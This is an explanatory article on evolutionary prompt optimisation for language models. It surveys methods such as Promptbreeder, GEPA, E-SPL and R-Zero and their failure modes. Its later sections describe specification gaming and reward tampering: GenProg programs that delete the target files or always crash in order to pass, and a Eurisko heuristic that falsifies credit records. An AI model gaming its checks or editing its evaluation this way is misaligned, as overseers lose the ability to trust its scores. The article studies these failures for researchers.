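# Lessons from interactive evolutionary computation for evolving prompts toward a fitness signal

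## What does it mean to evolve prompts toward a fitness signal?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on breeding. It keeps a set of candidate solutions (the population), scores each one, picks parents from the high scorers, and makes new candidates by altering or combining those parents. The new candidates replace weaker ones, and the cycle repeats. A candidate's score is its fitness, and the evaluator is the program, person or trained model that supplies the score. Engineers have evolved robot controllers and circuit designs this way for decades. Around 2023, several groups applied the method to prompts, the text that a large language model receives as input. A prompt population can consist of short instructions, system prompts (standing instructions that precede every request), or the problems a model trains on.

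Evolutionary search has a reputation for finding solutions that score well but that nobody wanted. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 first-hand stories of surprising results from researchers in the field, and they compare many of them to tales in which a genie grants a wish exactly as worded. Whether populations of prompts have the same problem depends on how they work, most of which a small example can show.

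### One turn of the loop

Suppose the task is arithmetic word problems. A program places each prompt ahead of the same 20 problems and counts how many the language model then gets right. The population has five prompts, with invented scores:

| | Prompt | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer the question. | 8 |
| B | Solve the problem step by step. | 13 |
| C | Give only the final number. | 6 |
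| D | List the quantities you know, then calculate. | 12 |
| E | You are a patient maths teacher. | 9 |

In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random, here two, and the highest scorer becomes a parent. D beats A in the first draw, and B beats E in the second. The algorithm then prompts a language model to combine both parents and change something. The model returns "List the quantities you know, solve step by step, and check the result against the question." This child gets 15 problems right and replaces C, the lowest scorer. The population's average rises from 9.6 to 11.4, and the next turn begins with the new five.

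The variation step produces the child. Mutation alters one parent, and crossover combines two. Older algorithms do both at random, which suits strings of numbers better than sentences. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead, because changing words independently ignores the connections that keep a prompt readable. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, 2023) had already shown that a model can do crossover simply by being given the parents in a prompt, with its output taken as their offspring. For language-model mutation, the prompt contains a single parent and a request to rewrite it.

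Real systems differ in how they select prompts. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) draws two candidates, mutates the winner, and overwrites the loser with the result, scoring each prompt on a random batch of 100 questions with known answers. One version of Guo and colleagues' method uses a "roulette wheel", where a prompt's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. In the example, B would have a chance of 13/48, or 27%, and even C would have 12.5%. With tournaments of two, B wins 40% of the time and C never does. If a bug in the scoring program lifts B to 20, its roulette share rises to 36%, but its tournament chances stay at 40% because a tournament uses only the order of the scores. Tournaments therefore limit how quickly a candidate with an inflated score can take over, but they don't stop it from winning.

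### Programs, pictures and prompts

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over computer programs. It usually stores a program such as (x + 3) × y as a tree, with the multiplication at the top and the numbers and variables at the tips. Crossover cuts a branch from one parent and grafts it onto another, and mutation swaps a branch for a random new one. The algorithm then runs each offspring and compares what it does with what the user wanted.

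Fernando and colleagues apply the idea directly to prompts, treating a prompt as a language model's program. The comparison works well for scoring, since the evaluator judges both programs and prompts by what happens when they run. It works less well for variation, because a random graft is unrelated to the task, whereas a language model's rewrite of a prompt reflects the model's biases about what a good prompt looks like.

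In interactive evolution, a person's judgement serves as the fitness. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveys about 250 papers on it and names the biologist Richard Dawkins's biomorphs as the first case. These were small branching line drawings that appeared in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls a program that showed a parent in the middle of the screen with its slightly different offspring around it. When the user clicked on one, it moved to the centre and a new brood appeared. After enough generations, the drawings looked like insects and flowers. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, explains that the computer generates all the variants by random change and the user only chooses among them.

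The user selects biomorphs by the look of the whole figure and never sees the numbers that the computer mutates. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) describes how each biomorph is drawn from nine whole numbers. Eight of them define a set of vectors, most in mirror-image pairs, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. The program draws a vertical line, splits it into two mirrored branches, splits each of those, and so on. A mutation raises or lowers one of the nine numbers by one, which can alter branches all over the figure.

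In biological terms, the numbers are the genotype and the drawing is the phenotype. In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, Sims (1991) applied the same split to images computed from equations, varying the equations and selecting among the resulting images. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes a later installation where museum visitors bred pictures by standing in front of the ones they liked among 16 screens. The visitors didn't need to understand the mathematics behind the pictures.

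A prompt plays the same role as the equation. The evaluator scores the answers a model gives after reading the prompt, and that score becomes the prompt's fitness. The score can be hard to predict from the wording. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Fernando and colleagues' method arrived at the single word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9%, while a rival method's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2%. Because fitness depends on the model's answers, the same prompt can score differently with a different model.

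### Three sources of fitness

A program is usually the most consistent evaluator and uses the fewest resources. It can measure how far a simulated robot walks before falling, or compare a model's answer with a key. But someone has to be able to write the check in advance. Nobody can do that for a pleasing image or a comfortable hearing-aid setting, so people have to judge these themselves, even though they get tired and programs don't. This is why Takagi's survey has so many such cases.

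The third source is a learned judge, a model that stands in for a more expensive evaluator. It may be fitted to people's past ratings, or it may be a general language model prompted to grade. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers *DEEVO*, a method that stages debates between language models and uses the win rate as fitness. DEEVO is meant for tasks that have no numerical score.

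Practical systems mix sources of fitness. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a population of prompts evaluated by both language models and rules. A prompt that violates a business rule gets zero fitness or is filtered out before selection, so company policy can't be traded off against other goals. The stated reason is to prevent "evolutionary drift" from breaking safety or policy requirements. This is sensible, but it protects only the requirements that someone has written as rules.

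Sources of fitness scores fail in different ways. A faulty program makes the same mistake every time, so a population can converge on candidates that score well because of it. A person's standards change over time. A learned judge can be consistent but still misjudge candidates unlike those it was trained on, and a search that keeps producing new candidates is likely to find some of these.

### Where language model training comes in

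A language model first learns to predict text. Further training then shapes how it responds to requests, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an update to the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) makes the better answers more likely. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) uses a common type of update rule. If r is the reward for one answer and V is the average reward for all the answers to that problem under the same system prompt, the update pushes the answer's probability up or down in proportion to r − V. For example, if one of four answers is correct and receives 1 while the others receive 0, then V is 0.25, the correct answer gets a push of +0.75, and each wrong answer gets −0.25.

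In reinforcement learning, a program can compute the reward for mathematics and code by comparing the final answer with a reference or by running tests. Essays and advice have no single reference answer, so developers use models as graders, such as reward models, which learn from people's judgements to predict which answer they would prefer. Reward plays the same role as fitness in prompt evolution and comes from the same sources, but reinforcement learning uses it to adjust the model's weights, while prompt evolution rewrites text that people can read.

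Evolving prompts can be an alternative to training a model's weights, or the two can be combined. *GEPA* (2025) evolves only the prompts, using a language model's written reflections on what went wrong. Across six tasks it beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Zhang and colleagues do both at once, using the same rewards to evolve system prompts and update the weights. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) evolves the training problems instead. A language model with fixed weights rewrites each problem, and the rewrite tends to be kept if it seems harder for the solver, the model being trained. The solver then trains on its own majority answers, with no outside answer key, so a bad problem that scores well can affect the solver's weights.

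### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Fitness is nearly always a proxy for something else. Someone who scores prompts on 20 word problems wants a model that is good at word problems in general, and at first, prompts that do better on the 20 usually do better in general too. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) applies this to optimisation, where optimising a proxy can weaken its correlation with the purpose. If all 20 problems happened to have whole-number answers, a prompt that told the model to round everything could raise the test score while making the model worse at other problems. The more rewrites the search tries, the more likely it is to find such a prompt.

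Specification gaming means scoring well on the fitness function without achieving what its designer intended. In reinforcement learning it is usually called reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Whether a result counts as gaming depends on the designer's goal, since the flipped block is, as they note, a success for someone who only wants to test the algorithm.

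Pilgrim and colleagues' own experiment is a borderline case. They ran populations of 20 agents through 25 rounds of sums with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free but every output token (a word or part of a word) cost 1. New agents replaced bankrupt ones. Each new agent got a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent received the payment rule or any feedback, so none could have deliberately exploited the rule.

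Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% where tokens cost money. The second market didn't reward wrong answers, but such sums take written working. Agents that wrote less got more of them wrong, so selection for brevity lowered accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues say only that this looks "somewhat like reward hacking". Their caution seems right, because the market charged for length and the agents evolved to give short answers. A company that used this rule and also wanted correct sums would still have good reason to call the outcome a failure.

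### When a failure carries over

Much of what people know about how evolutionary search fails comes from evolving robots, programs and pictures. A failure from that literature carries over to prompts only if its cause is present in prompt evolution and someone has observed the effect there. Otherwise it is an analogy, which can still be a good reason to run an experiment.

The token market meets both criteria for one old failure, the loss of a trait left out of the fitness signal. The cause is a correlation between length and accuracy, which Pilgrim and colleagues found across agents in every condition (0.82 overall), and the effect is the collapse to 10%. This holds for system prompts on one kind of sum, but it doesn't settle anything about populations of training problems, which have a different kind of fitness.

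The second half of the test is harder to meet than it looks, because a population can change without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third, neutral condition that removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and token use from 310 to 383. Neither change was statistically significant with ten runs, but both could reflect drift caused by the rewriting model. Compared with this neutral condition, selection explains both changes in accuracy and the shorter answers in the token market. It does not clearly explain the longer answers in the accuracy market, where token use rose from 312 to 443, because more than half of that rise also appeared without selection.

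The older literature has the same difficulty. Martin and colleagues found that random mutation produces some biomorph shapes many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that in simulations a common, moderately fit shape can take over a population ahead of a fitter but rarer one. A prompt population may likewise drift toward a bad habit because of the model that rewrites the prompts. Without a neutral run or an equivalent, an experiment can show that the effect occurred but not whether the fitness signal caused it.

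## How are prompt populations evolved for language model training?

Methods that evolve prompts for language models differ greatly in how much they select among prompts, and selection can explain a failure only in methods that use it. Some methods rewrite thousands of training instructions and discard only the obvious failures. Others make system prompts compete while the model trains, and still others evolve prompts without changing the model's weights. A related group trains a second model to write problems, which resembles evolution but has no population.

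### Evolved instructions as training data

Developers teach a language model to follow instructions by training it on examples that pair a request with a good answer. Difficult examples take people a lot of effort to write, so most handwritten ones are easy or moderate. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which uses a language model to make existing instructions harder. Each round has four steps:

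1. The program takes every instruction in a pool, which starts with 52,000 instructions from an existing dataset called Alpaca.
2. For each instruction, it picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five deepen the instruction by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, making general terms concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as code. The sixth broadens the pool by asking for a new, rarer instruction from the same domain.
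3. ChatGPT does the rewrite and then answers the new instruction.
4. A filter removes failed rewrites, and their originals go back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

The deepening prompts are written to make each instruction only "a bit harder", with at most 10 to 20 added words, because a pool full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse.

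The filter rejects a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original, or if it contains words copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt". It also rejects a rewrite if the answer to it is short and contains "sorry", or consists only of punctuation and common words like "the", and it keeps all the others. Four rounds turned the 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

This is very weak selection. The filter doesn't score rewrites, so an excellent one has no advantage over a poor one that also passes, and instructions don't compete to stay in the pool. The instructions get harder because the model is prompted to write harder ones.

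To test the data, the researchers trained a small model, LLaMA 7B, on 70,000 evolved instructions. They compared it with Vicuna, a version of the same model trained on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Annotators who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the model trained on evolved instructions. Its win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a test set the researchers had built to include more hard instructions, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test set.

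### Evolving the rewriting prompt

Evol-Instruct's rewriting prompts are handwritten, and advice that makes a coding task harder may not suit a chat. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, therefore evolved the rewriting prompt itself. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts with a general prompt that tells a language model to list ways of making an instruction harder, plan a rewrite, carry it out, and fix anything unreasonable. One step of the search works like this:

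1. A language model uses the current prompt to rewrite 10 instructions.
2. An optimiser model (GPT-4) reads the results, lists what went wrong, and revises the prompt. It does this five times independently, which gives five candidates.
3. Each candidate rewrites 50 other instructions, and the rewriting model answers them.
4. Simple rules count the failures. The candidate with the lowest failure rate, the number of failures divided by 50, becomes the current prompt.

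After ten steps, or earlier if the failure rate stops falling, the winning prompt rewrites the whole dataset.

The rules detect three kinds of failed rewrite from the model's replies. In "stagnant complexity", the rewrite is no harder than the original and often just states the answer, so the model replies with something like "Thank you for the information" and asks what to do next. In "insufficient qualification", the rewrite lacks a necessary detail, and the reply starts with "Sure" and ends with a question. In "loss of key information", the rewrite drops material from the original. For example, a request to classify a dog, a cat and an ant became a detailed request to sort "the provided objects" into seven categories, but no longer listed the objects. The reply contained the words "please provide", which signal this kind of failure.

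These rules miss many flaws. Zeng and colleagues also used a language model to look for flaws in rewrites of 200 GSM8K questions, and sorted them into nine kinds. Some rewrites contained contradictions or impossible calculations, changed the original question, or no longer asked a clear question. Others added complications that were sudden, excessive, irrelevant or confusing. For example, a rewrite of a question about how many crackers someone ate added the conditions that she stand on one foot, blindfolded, while reciting the alphabet backwards. The ninth kind made the question easier, as when a rewrite of a question about a shoe discount included the answer.

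In one example, the language model misdiagnosed an error. A question about a restaurant order priced chicken at both $3 and $2 per kilogram, and the language model attributed the contradiction to the rewrite, although the previous version already contained both prices. A model can answer a question like this without asking for more information, and the rules then count it as a success. In that case, the error affects the search only if the optimiser model detects it in step 2.

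Even so, Auto Evol-Instruct beat Evol-Instruct's handwritten prompts. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 56.9% on GSM8K after training on the original 7,000 problems, 63.2% after training on Evol-Instruct's versions, and 70.7% with Auto Evol-Instruct. Much of the gain depends on the rewriting model, since Auto Evol-Instruct's score was only 64.4% when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting instead of GPT-4. Accuracy rose with the number of search steps up to 12 and then fell rapidly, so selecting for a low failure rate is evidently not the same as selecting for good training data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the rewriting prompt may have accumulated superfluous information.

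### System prompts evolved during training

Zhang and colleagues apply much stronger selection in Evolutionary System Prompt Learning (E-SPL). Each system prompt is a list of short principles for solving problems, and the population grows from a single prompt as the model trains. E-SPL compares the prompts by the rewards that training already produces, so it needs no separate evaluation.

In the maths experiments, each training step uses 10 problems and 3 system prompts. The model attempts every problem 5 times under each prompt, for 150 attempts, or rollouts. The r − V rule uses the rewards to update the model's weights, and the three prompts are ranked by their average reward.

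E-SPL uses only the ranking because raw scores from different steps aren't comparable. Batches vary in difficulty, and the model's weights change between steps. TrueSkill, a system for rating game players from their match results, converts the rankings into an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ for each prompt. Prompts with a higher μ + 2σ are more likely to compete in the next step. For example, a well-tested prompt with μ = 28 and σ = 1 has a value of 30, while a newer one with μ = 26 and σ = 3 has a value of 32, so the newer prompt is more likely to compete.

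Only the best of the three prompts reproduces by mutation. A reference model, whose weights stay fixed, does the editing:

1. It summarises the attempts at problems where the prompt led to both successes and failures.
2. It compares them to work out which principles helped, which hurt, and what was missing.
3. It proposes at most two edits per problem.
4. It merges the proposals into one revision, keeping each principle to about 32 words.

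The child inherits its parent's μ, but E-SPL adds 1 to σ² because the child is still untested. If the parent's σ is 2, the child's is √5, or about 2.24. A child therefore always starts with a higher selection score than its parent, and keeps that score only if it does well.

E-SPL also does crossover in about a fifth of training steps. It finds the problems on which each prompt did best, and the reference model tries to identify the principles behind those successes and edits them into the prompt that performs best overall.

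Zhang and colleagues tested the method on competition maths with the model DeepSeek-v3.1. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.6 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Prompt evolution only | 57.3 | 48.6 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| E-SPL (both) | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 |

The BeyondAIME result is the most convincing. The model trained on past problems from AIME, an American school competition, and was then tested on problems at least as hard. Three E-SPL runs averaged 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. E-SPL makes three times as many attempts per problem as the ordinary training it is compared with, but when Zhang and colleagues gave ordinary training the same number of attempts, it reached only 39.2%.

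The AIME 2025 result is weaker evidence. That test has only 30 problems, so a lead of 4.3 points is little more than one problem. Most of the results outside BeyondAIME also come from single runs. The bottom row of the table mixes two versions of E-SPL. Crossover raised the HMMT score from 51.6% to 52.7% but lowered the BeyondAIME score from 45.1% to 44.5%, so it isn't clear that crossover helps.

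Some false principles also survive selection. One evolved prompt contained a formula for the largest number that always divides a product such as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3). For this product the formula gives 12, but the correct answer is 24, because one of any four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 4, which supplies an extra factor of 2. A prompt's rating depends on how many problems the model gets right, so a flawed rule can survive if it helps more often than it hurts. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can at least spot such a rule in the prompt and correct it.

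### Prompts evolved instead of weights

Earlier prompt evolution methods did not change the model's weights. EvoPrompt, by Guo and colleagues, starts from a set of handwritten prompts and uses fixed instructions for mutation and crossover. Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues, evolves those instructions too. Each task prompt P has a mutation prompt M, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and the model's response to M followed by P is the new task prompt. A further prompt rewrites M in the same way. In an earlier method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, prompts stopped improving after about three rounds. To avoid this, Promptbreeder picks at random from nine ways of making a child, one of which ignores the parents and asks for "A list of 100 hints" about the task.

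*GEPA* gives the rewriting model much more information. It evolves prompts for systems that may call a language model several times, for example once to write a search query and again to answer the question. One round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a candidate and runs it on a small batch of problems.
2. A language model reads the full record of what happened, including the reasoning and any text from the evaluator, such as an error message or a list of failed requirements.
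3. It works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the system's prompts.
4. The new version tries the same batch. If its score improves, the algorithm tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the population.

In one system that searches for documents twice, the starting prompt only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary. The evolved prompt explained that the second search should find what the first had missed and warned against just paraphrasing the original question.

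GEPA chooses parent prompts by their performance on individual problems. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only problem 4. An algorithm that picks the highest average would always choose A. GEPA first drops B, because A solves every problem B solves and one more. The remaining prompts, A and C, form the Pareto front. A has the best score on three problems and C on one, so A has a 75% chance of becoming the parent and C has 25%. In a comparison on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always picking the best candidate raised it by 6.1.

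With the model Qwen3 8B, nearly all of GEPA's average lead over reinforcement learning came from two of the six tasks, both of which involve finding and combining documents. GEPA led by 19 points on one and almost 14 on the other. On the other four tasks, its average lead was under one point, and reinforcement learning scored higher on AIME 2025, 38% to 32%. GEPA's rewriting model also had access to the evaluator's comments, while reinforcement learning used only the numerical reward. The comparison therefore shows that prompt evolution can be a good use of a small number of attempts, but it doesn't separate the effect of evolution from the effect of better feedback.

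The researchers also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts for making a model fail. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly and contain everything needed to solve it. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. A reader might find this prompt odd but would have little reason to expect such a large effect.

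### Problem generators trained against a solver

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) needs neither the existing instructions that Evol-Instruct requires nor the problems with known answers that E-SPL requires. It starts with two copies of the same language model and trains one to generate problems and the other to solve them. In each round, the generator first learns to write difficult maths questions while the solver's weights stay fixed. The solver then trains on questions from the generator, whose weights now stay fixed.

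To score a question, the solver answers it 10 times. The most common answer becomes the reference answer, and p̂ is the fraction of the 10 that match it. The generator's reward for the question is then

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|.

If 5 of the 10 answers match, the reward is 1. It falls to 0.4 if 8 match and to 0 if all 10 do. A penalty for repetition then reduces the reward. If a quarter of the questions in a batch form a cluster with similar wording, each of them loses 0.25. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *R-Diverse* that this penalty compares questions only within a batch, so old kinds of question can return in later rounds.

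After a few training steps, the generator writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question 10 times, and the program keeps the questions for which 3 to 7 of the answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

R-Zero therefore rewards disagreement among the solver's answers, whether or not any of them is right. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to remove many ambiguous or ill-posed questions, because the solver's answers to these often scatter. But if a question has two plausible readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the question earns the maximum reward and passes the filter. The reference answers also get worse as the questions get harder. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a sample, it agreed with 79% of the reference answers after the first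 round and 63% after the third.

The solver still improved at first. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 6.49 points on maths tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, though the scores in their main results table rise slightly more, from 42.6 to 49.9. In the same table, training on questions from an untrained generator brought the average to 45.0, so about a third of the improvement didn't depend on rewarding the generator. After the third round, performance dropped sharply, and smaller models began to decline sooner.

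R-Zero uses reinforcement learning to change a question generator's weights so that high-reward questions become more likely. Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, it does not keep good questions or derive new ones from them. Its failures are therefore evidence about the fitness signal more than about evolution. They matter for prompt populations because an evolutionary algorithm could use the same signal to select questions.

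Other generators use different reward signals. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. Absolute Zero, which writes coding tasks and checks the answers by running programs, gives the generator a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A task solved in 1 of 10 attempts earns 0.9, whereas R-Zero's formula would give 0.2 for the same fraction. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a learned judge to score the solver's answers and rewards the generator most when those scores are lowest. An impossible question could therefore earn as much as a hard one on that part of the reward.

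*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus to R-Zero's reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a question can confuse the solver without teaching it the intended skill, in this case tool use.

Yu and colleagues instead kept R-Zero's reward and added a small number of human-written examples. The generator saw up to five of them before writing each question, and the solver also trained on some. With about 11,600 examples available, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7 across nine tests, compared with 53.7 under R-Zero. That is a real gain for a small amount of human data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from better generated questions and how much from training the solver on human-written ones.

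The methods differ in what they vary, how they score it, and whether the result trains a model:

| Method | What varies | What scores it | Does the output train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | Training instructions | A pass/fail filter | Yes, as training examples |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | The prompt that rewrites instructions | The share of rewrites that fail simple rules | Yes, through the instructions it rewrites |
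| E-SPL | System prompts | Rankings by average reward during training | Yes, the weights train under these prompts |
| EvoPrompt | Task prompts | Performance on the task | No |
| Promptbreeder | Task prompts and the prompts that mutate them | Accuracy on questions with known answers | No |
| GEPA | The prompts in a system | Scores on individual problems | No |
| R-Zero | The generator's weights, and so its questions | How evenly the solver's answers split, minus a repetition penalty | Yes, as problems for the solver |

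## How have evolving populations exploited their fitness functions?

An evolutionary algorithm selects candidates only by their scores. A candidate that scores well because of a mistake in the fitness function is as likely to become a parent as one that scores well by doing the task, and its offspring inherit whatever produced the score. The candidate doesn't need to intend to exploit the mistake. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, writes that simple learning algorithms found such behaviours "more or less by accident", and that training reinforced them because they scored well.

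Lehman and colleagues collected most of the well-documented evolutionary cases. They requested submissions on the field's mailing lists, chose 32 stories from the 90 they received, and sorted them into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to biology. Grouping exploits by how the candidate got its score is more useful for preventing them, because a fix that stops one kind may not stop another.

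### The measure differs from the aim

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures in a simulated physical world. Their bodies were connected blocks, and a small neural network drove the joints. Sims wanted them to move across land, so he scored each creature by its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, turning their initial potential energy into speed. Some added a somersault to keep moving. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he began measuring its movement.

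Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and his first fitness function was the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. If their weight was evenly spread, their centre of gravity reached roughly 14.5 cm, slightly lower than that of a motionless tower 30 cm tall. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved.

Krcah then scored creatures by how high they raised the block that had started closest to the ground, so a standing tower earned nothing. Some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, however, and scored almost ten times better than before, which looked like a breakthrough from the numbers alone. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. Because the foot was the block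 being scored, a longer pole could earn a higher score without any jumping.

The repair changed which part of the body counted, but it failed because it still rewarded height at a single moment, and a tall body can easily get one of its parts high up. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing the task. In this case, a body could fall with little more than the right shape, without the well-timed forces at several joints that a jump needs.

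Sometimes the designer omits a requirement because it seems too obvious to mention. One group evolved a lens system that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological criterion as fitness. The top-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and an expert said nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

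Auto Evol-Instruct's question about eating crackers blindfolded on one foot is a similar failure, since a person setting maths problems would be unlikely to think to forbid it. The cause is only partly the same. In the lens and rock cases, selection favoured the absurd design because it scored best. In the cracker question, a language model added the absurd conditions, and the failure rules could not detect them.

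### The tests are incomplete

GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs bugs in C programs. Its user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg makes variants by deleting, copying or reordering pieces of the existing code, and runs the tests on each. Variants that pass more tests have more offspring, and the search succeeds when one passes them all.

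*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk by one of GenProg's developers, describes a small web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. The team had five tests, for things like fetching a page. GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests, which closed the security hole without failing any of the tests. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a high-quality repair.

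MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same items as the input.

Other gaps were in the software that ran the tests. The evaluator limited processor time to catch endless loops, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program performs no computation. In another case, two pieces of testing software interpreted the status number returned by a finished test differently. A crash therefore counted as a pass, and GenProg changed the program so that it always crashed.

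Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass the test, which takes little effort and doesn't require running a search. An empty program would pass a test that only requires finishing within ten seconds, or one that only checks that a particular bad string is absent from the output.

More tests help, but Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), looking back on GenProg in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, point out that any set of tests is a partial specification. Someone can always construct a program that passes the tests but fails requirements nobody wrote down. For this reason, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*, distinguish a patch's plausibility from its correctness. A plausible patch passes all the tests but may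 be incorrect.

Some deletions do no practical harm. GenProg repaired a weakness in OpenLDAP, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop. The removal limited request tags to 127, but the software defines only 30, so the patched program behaved exactly like the version its developers had fixed. Some repairs to PHP, a scripting language, disabled part of its text replacement. In a simulated web-server deployment with 12,000 past requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. Le Goues and colleagues conclude that how much such damage matters depends on how people use the software.

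Auto Evol-Instruct's failure rules are partial tests too, which is why the question with two prices for chicken can pass them.

### The candidate alters the evaluation

In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although all of them were plainly broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, which caused the scoring code to give perfect scores to that program and every other member of the population.

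Unlike the empty list, which left the sorting test intact, the deletion changed the scores of candidates that had done nothing unusual. From then on all the programs tied, so selection had no basis for preferring a working one. A single accidental deletion was enough to cause this, so the behaviour didn't need to spread, and the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over its neighbours. The obvious repair is to store the files where candidates can't write to them. A better formula for comparing outputs would not have the same effect.

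GenProg's programs also did things unrelated to their task. Weimer lists some that killed the process that had launched them and others that used up memory until the operating system began killing GenProg itself. Some sent the developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned them about looking like spammers. These behaviors may not have raised a score, but they show that the candidates could affect far more of the computer than a bug fix required.

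When candidates compete, their opponents are part of the evaluator. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

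A similar exploit occurred outside standard evolutionary computation in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko kept a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave credit to those responsible for valuable discoveries. One heuristic earned credit by inserting its own name as the author of high-value items it hadn't produced. This was possible because the system stored credit records as ordinary data that heuristics could edit.

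*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Victoria Krakovna maintains, includes this story and a second one about Eurisko. The program won a fleet design competition two years in a row by exploiting the rules, for example by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. That is much less troubling than the heuristic falsifying the record that determined its own rating, because the fleets won under the rules as written.

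Krakovna and colleagues call it reward tampering when a system changes the stored form of its objective. They point out that every objective is stored somewhere, whether in a file or in a person's head. A prompt can't delete a file itself, but a model following the prompt may be able to if it has tools. Searches in which language models write the candidates have also produced exploits.

### The data contain an unintended pattern

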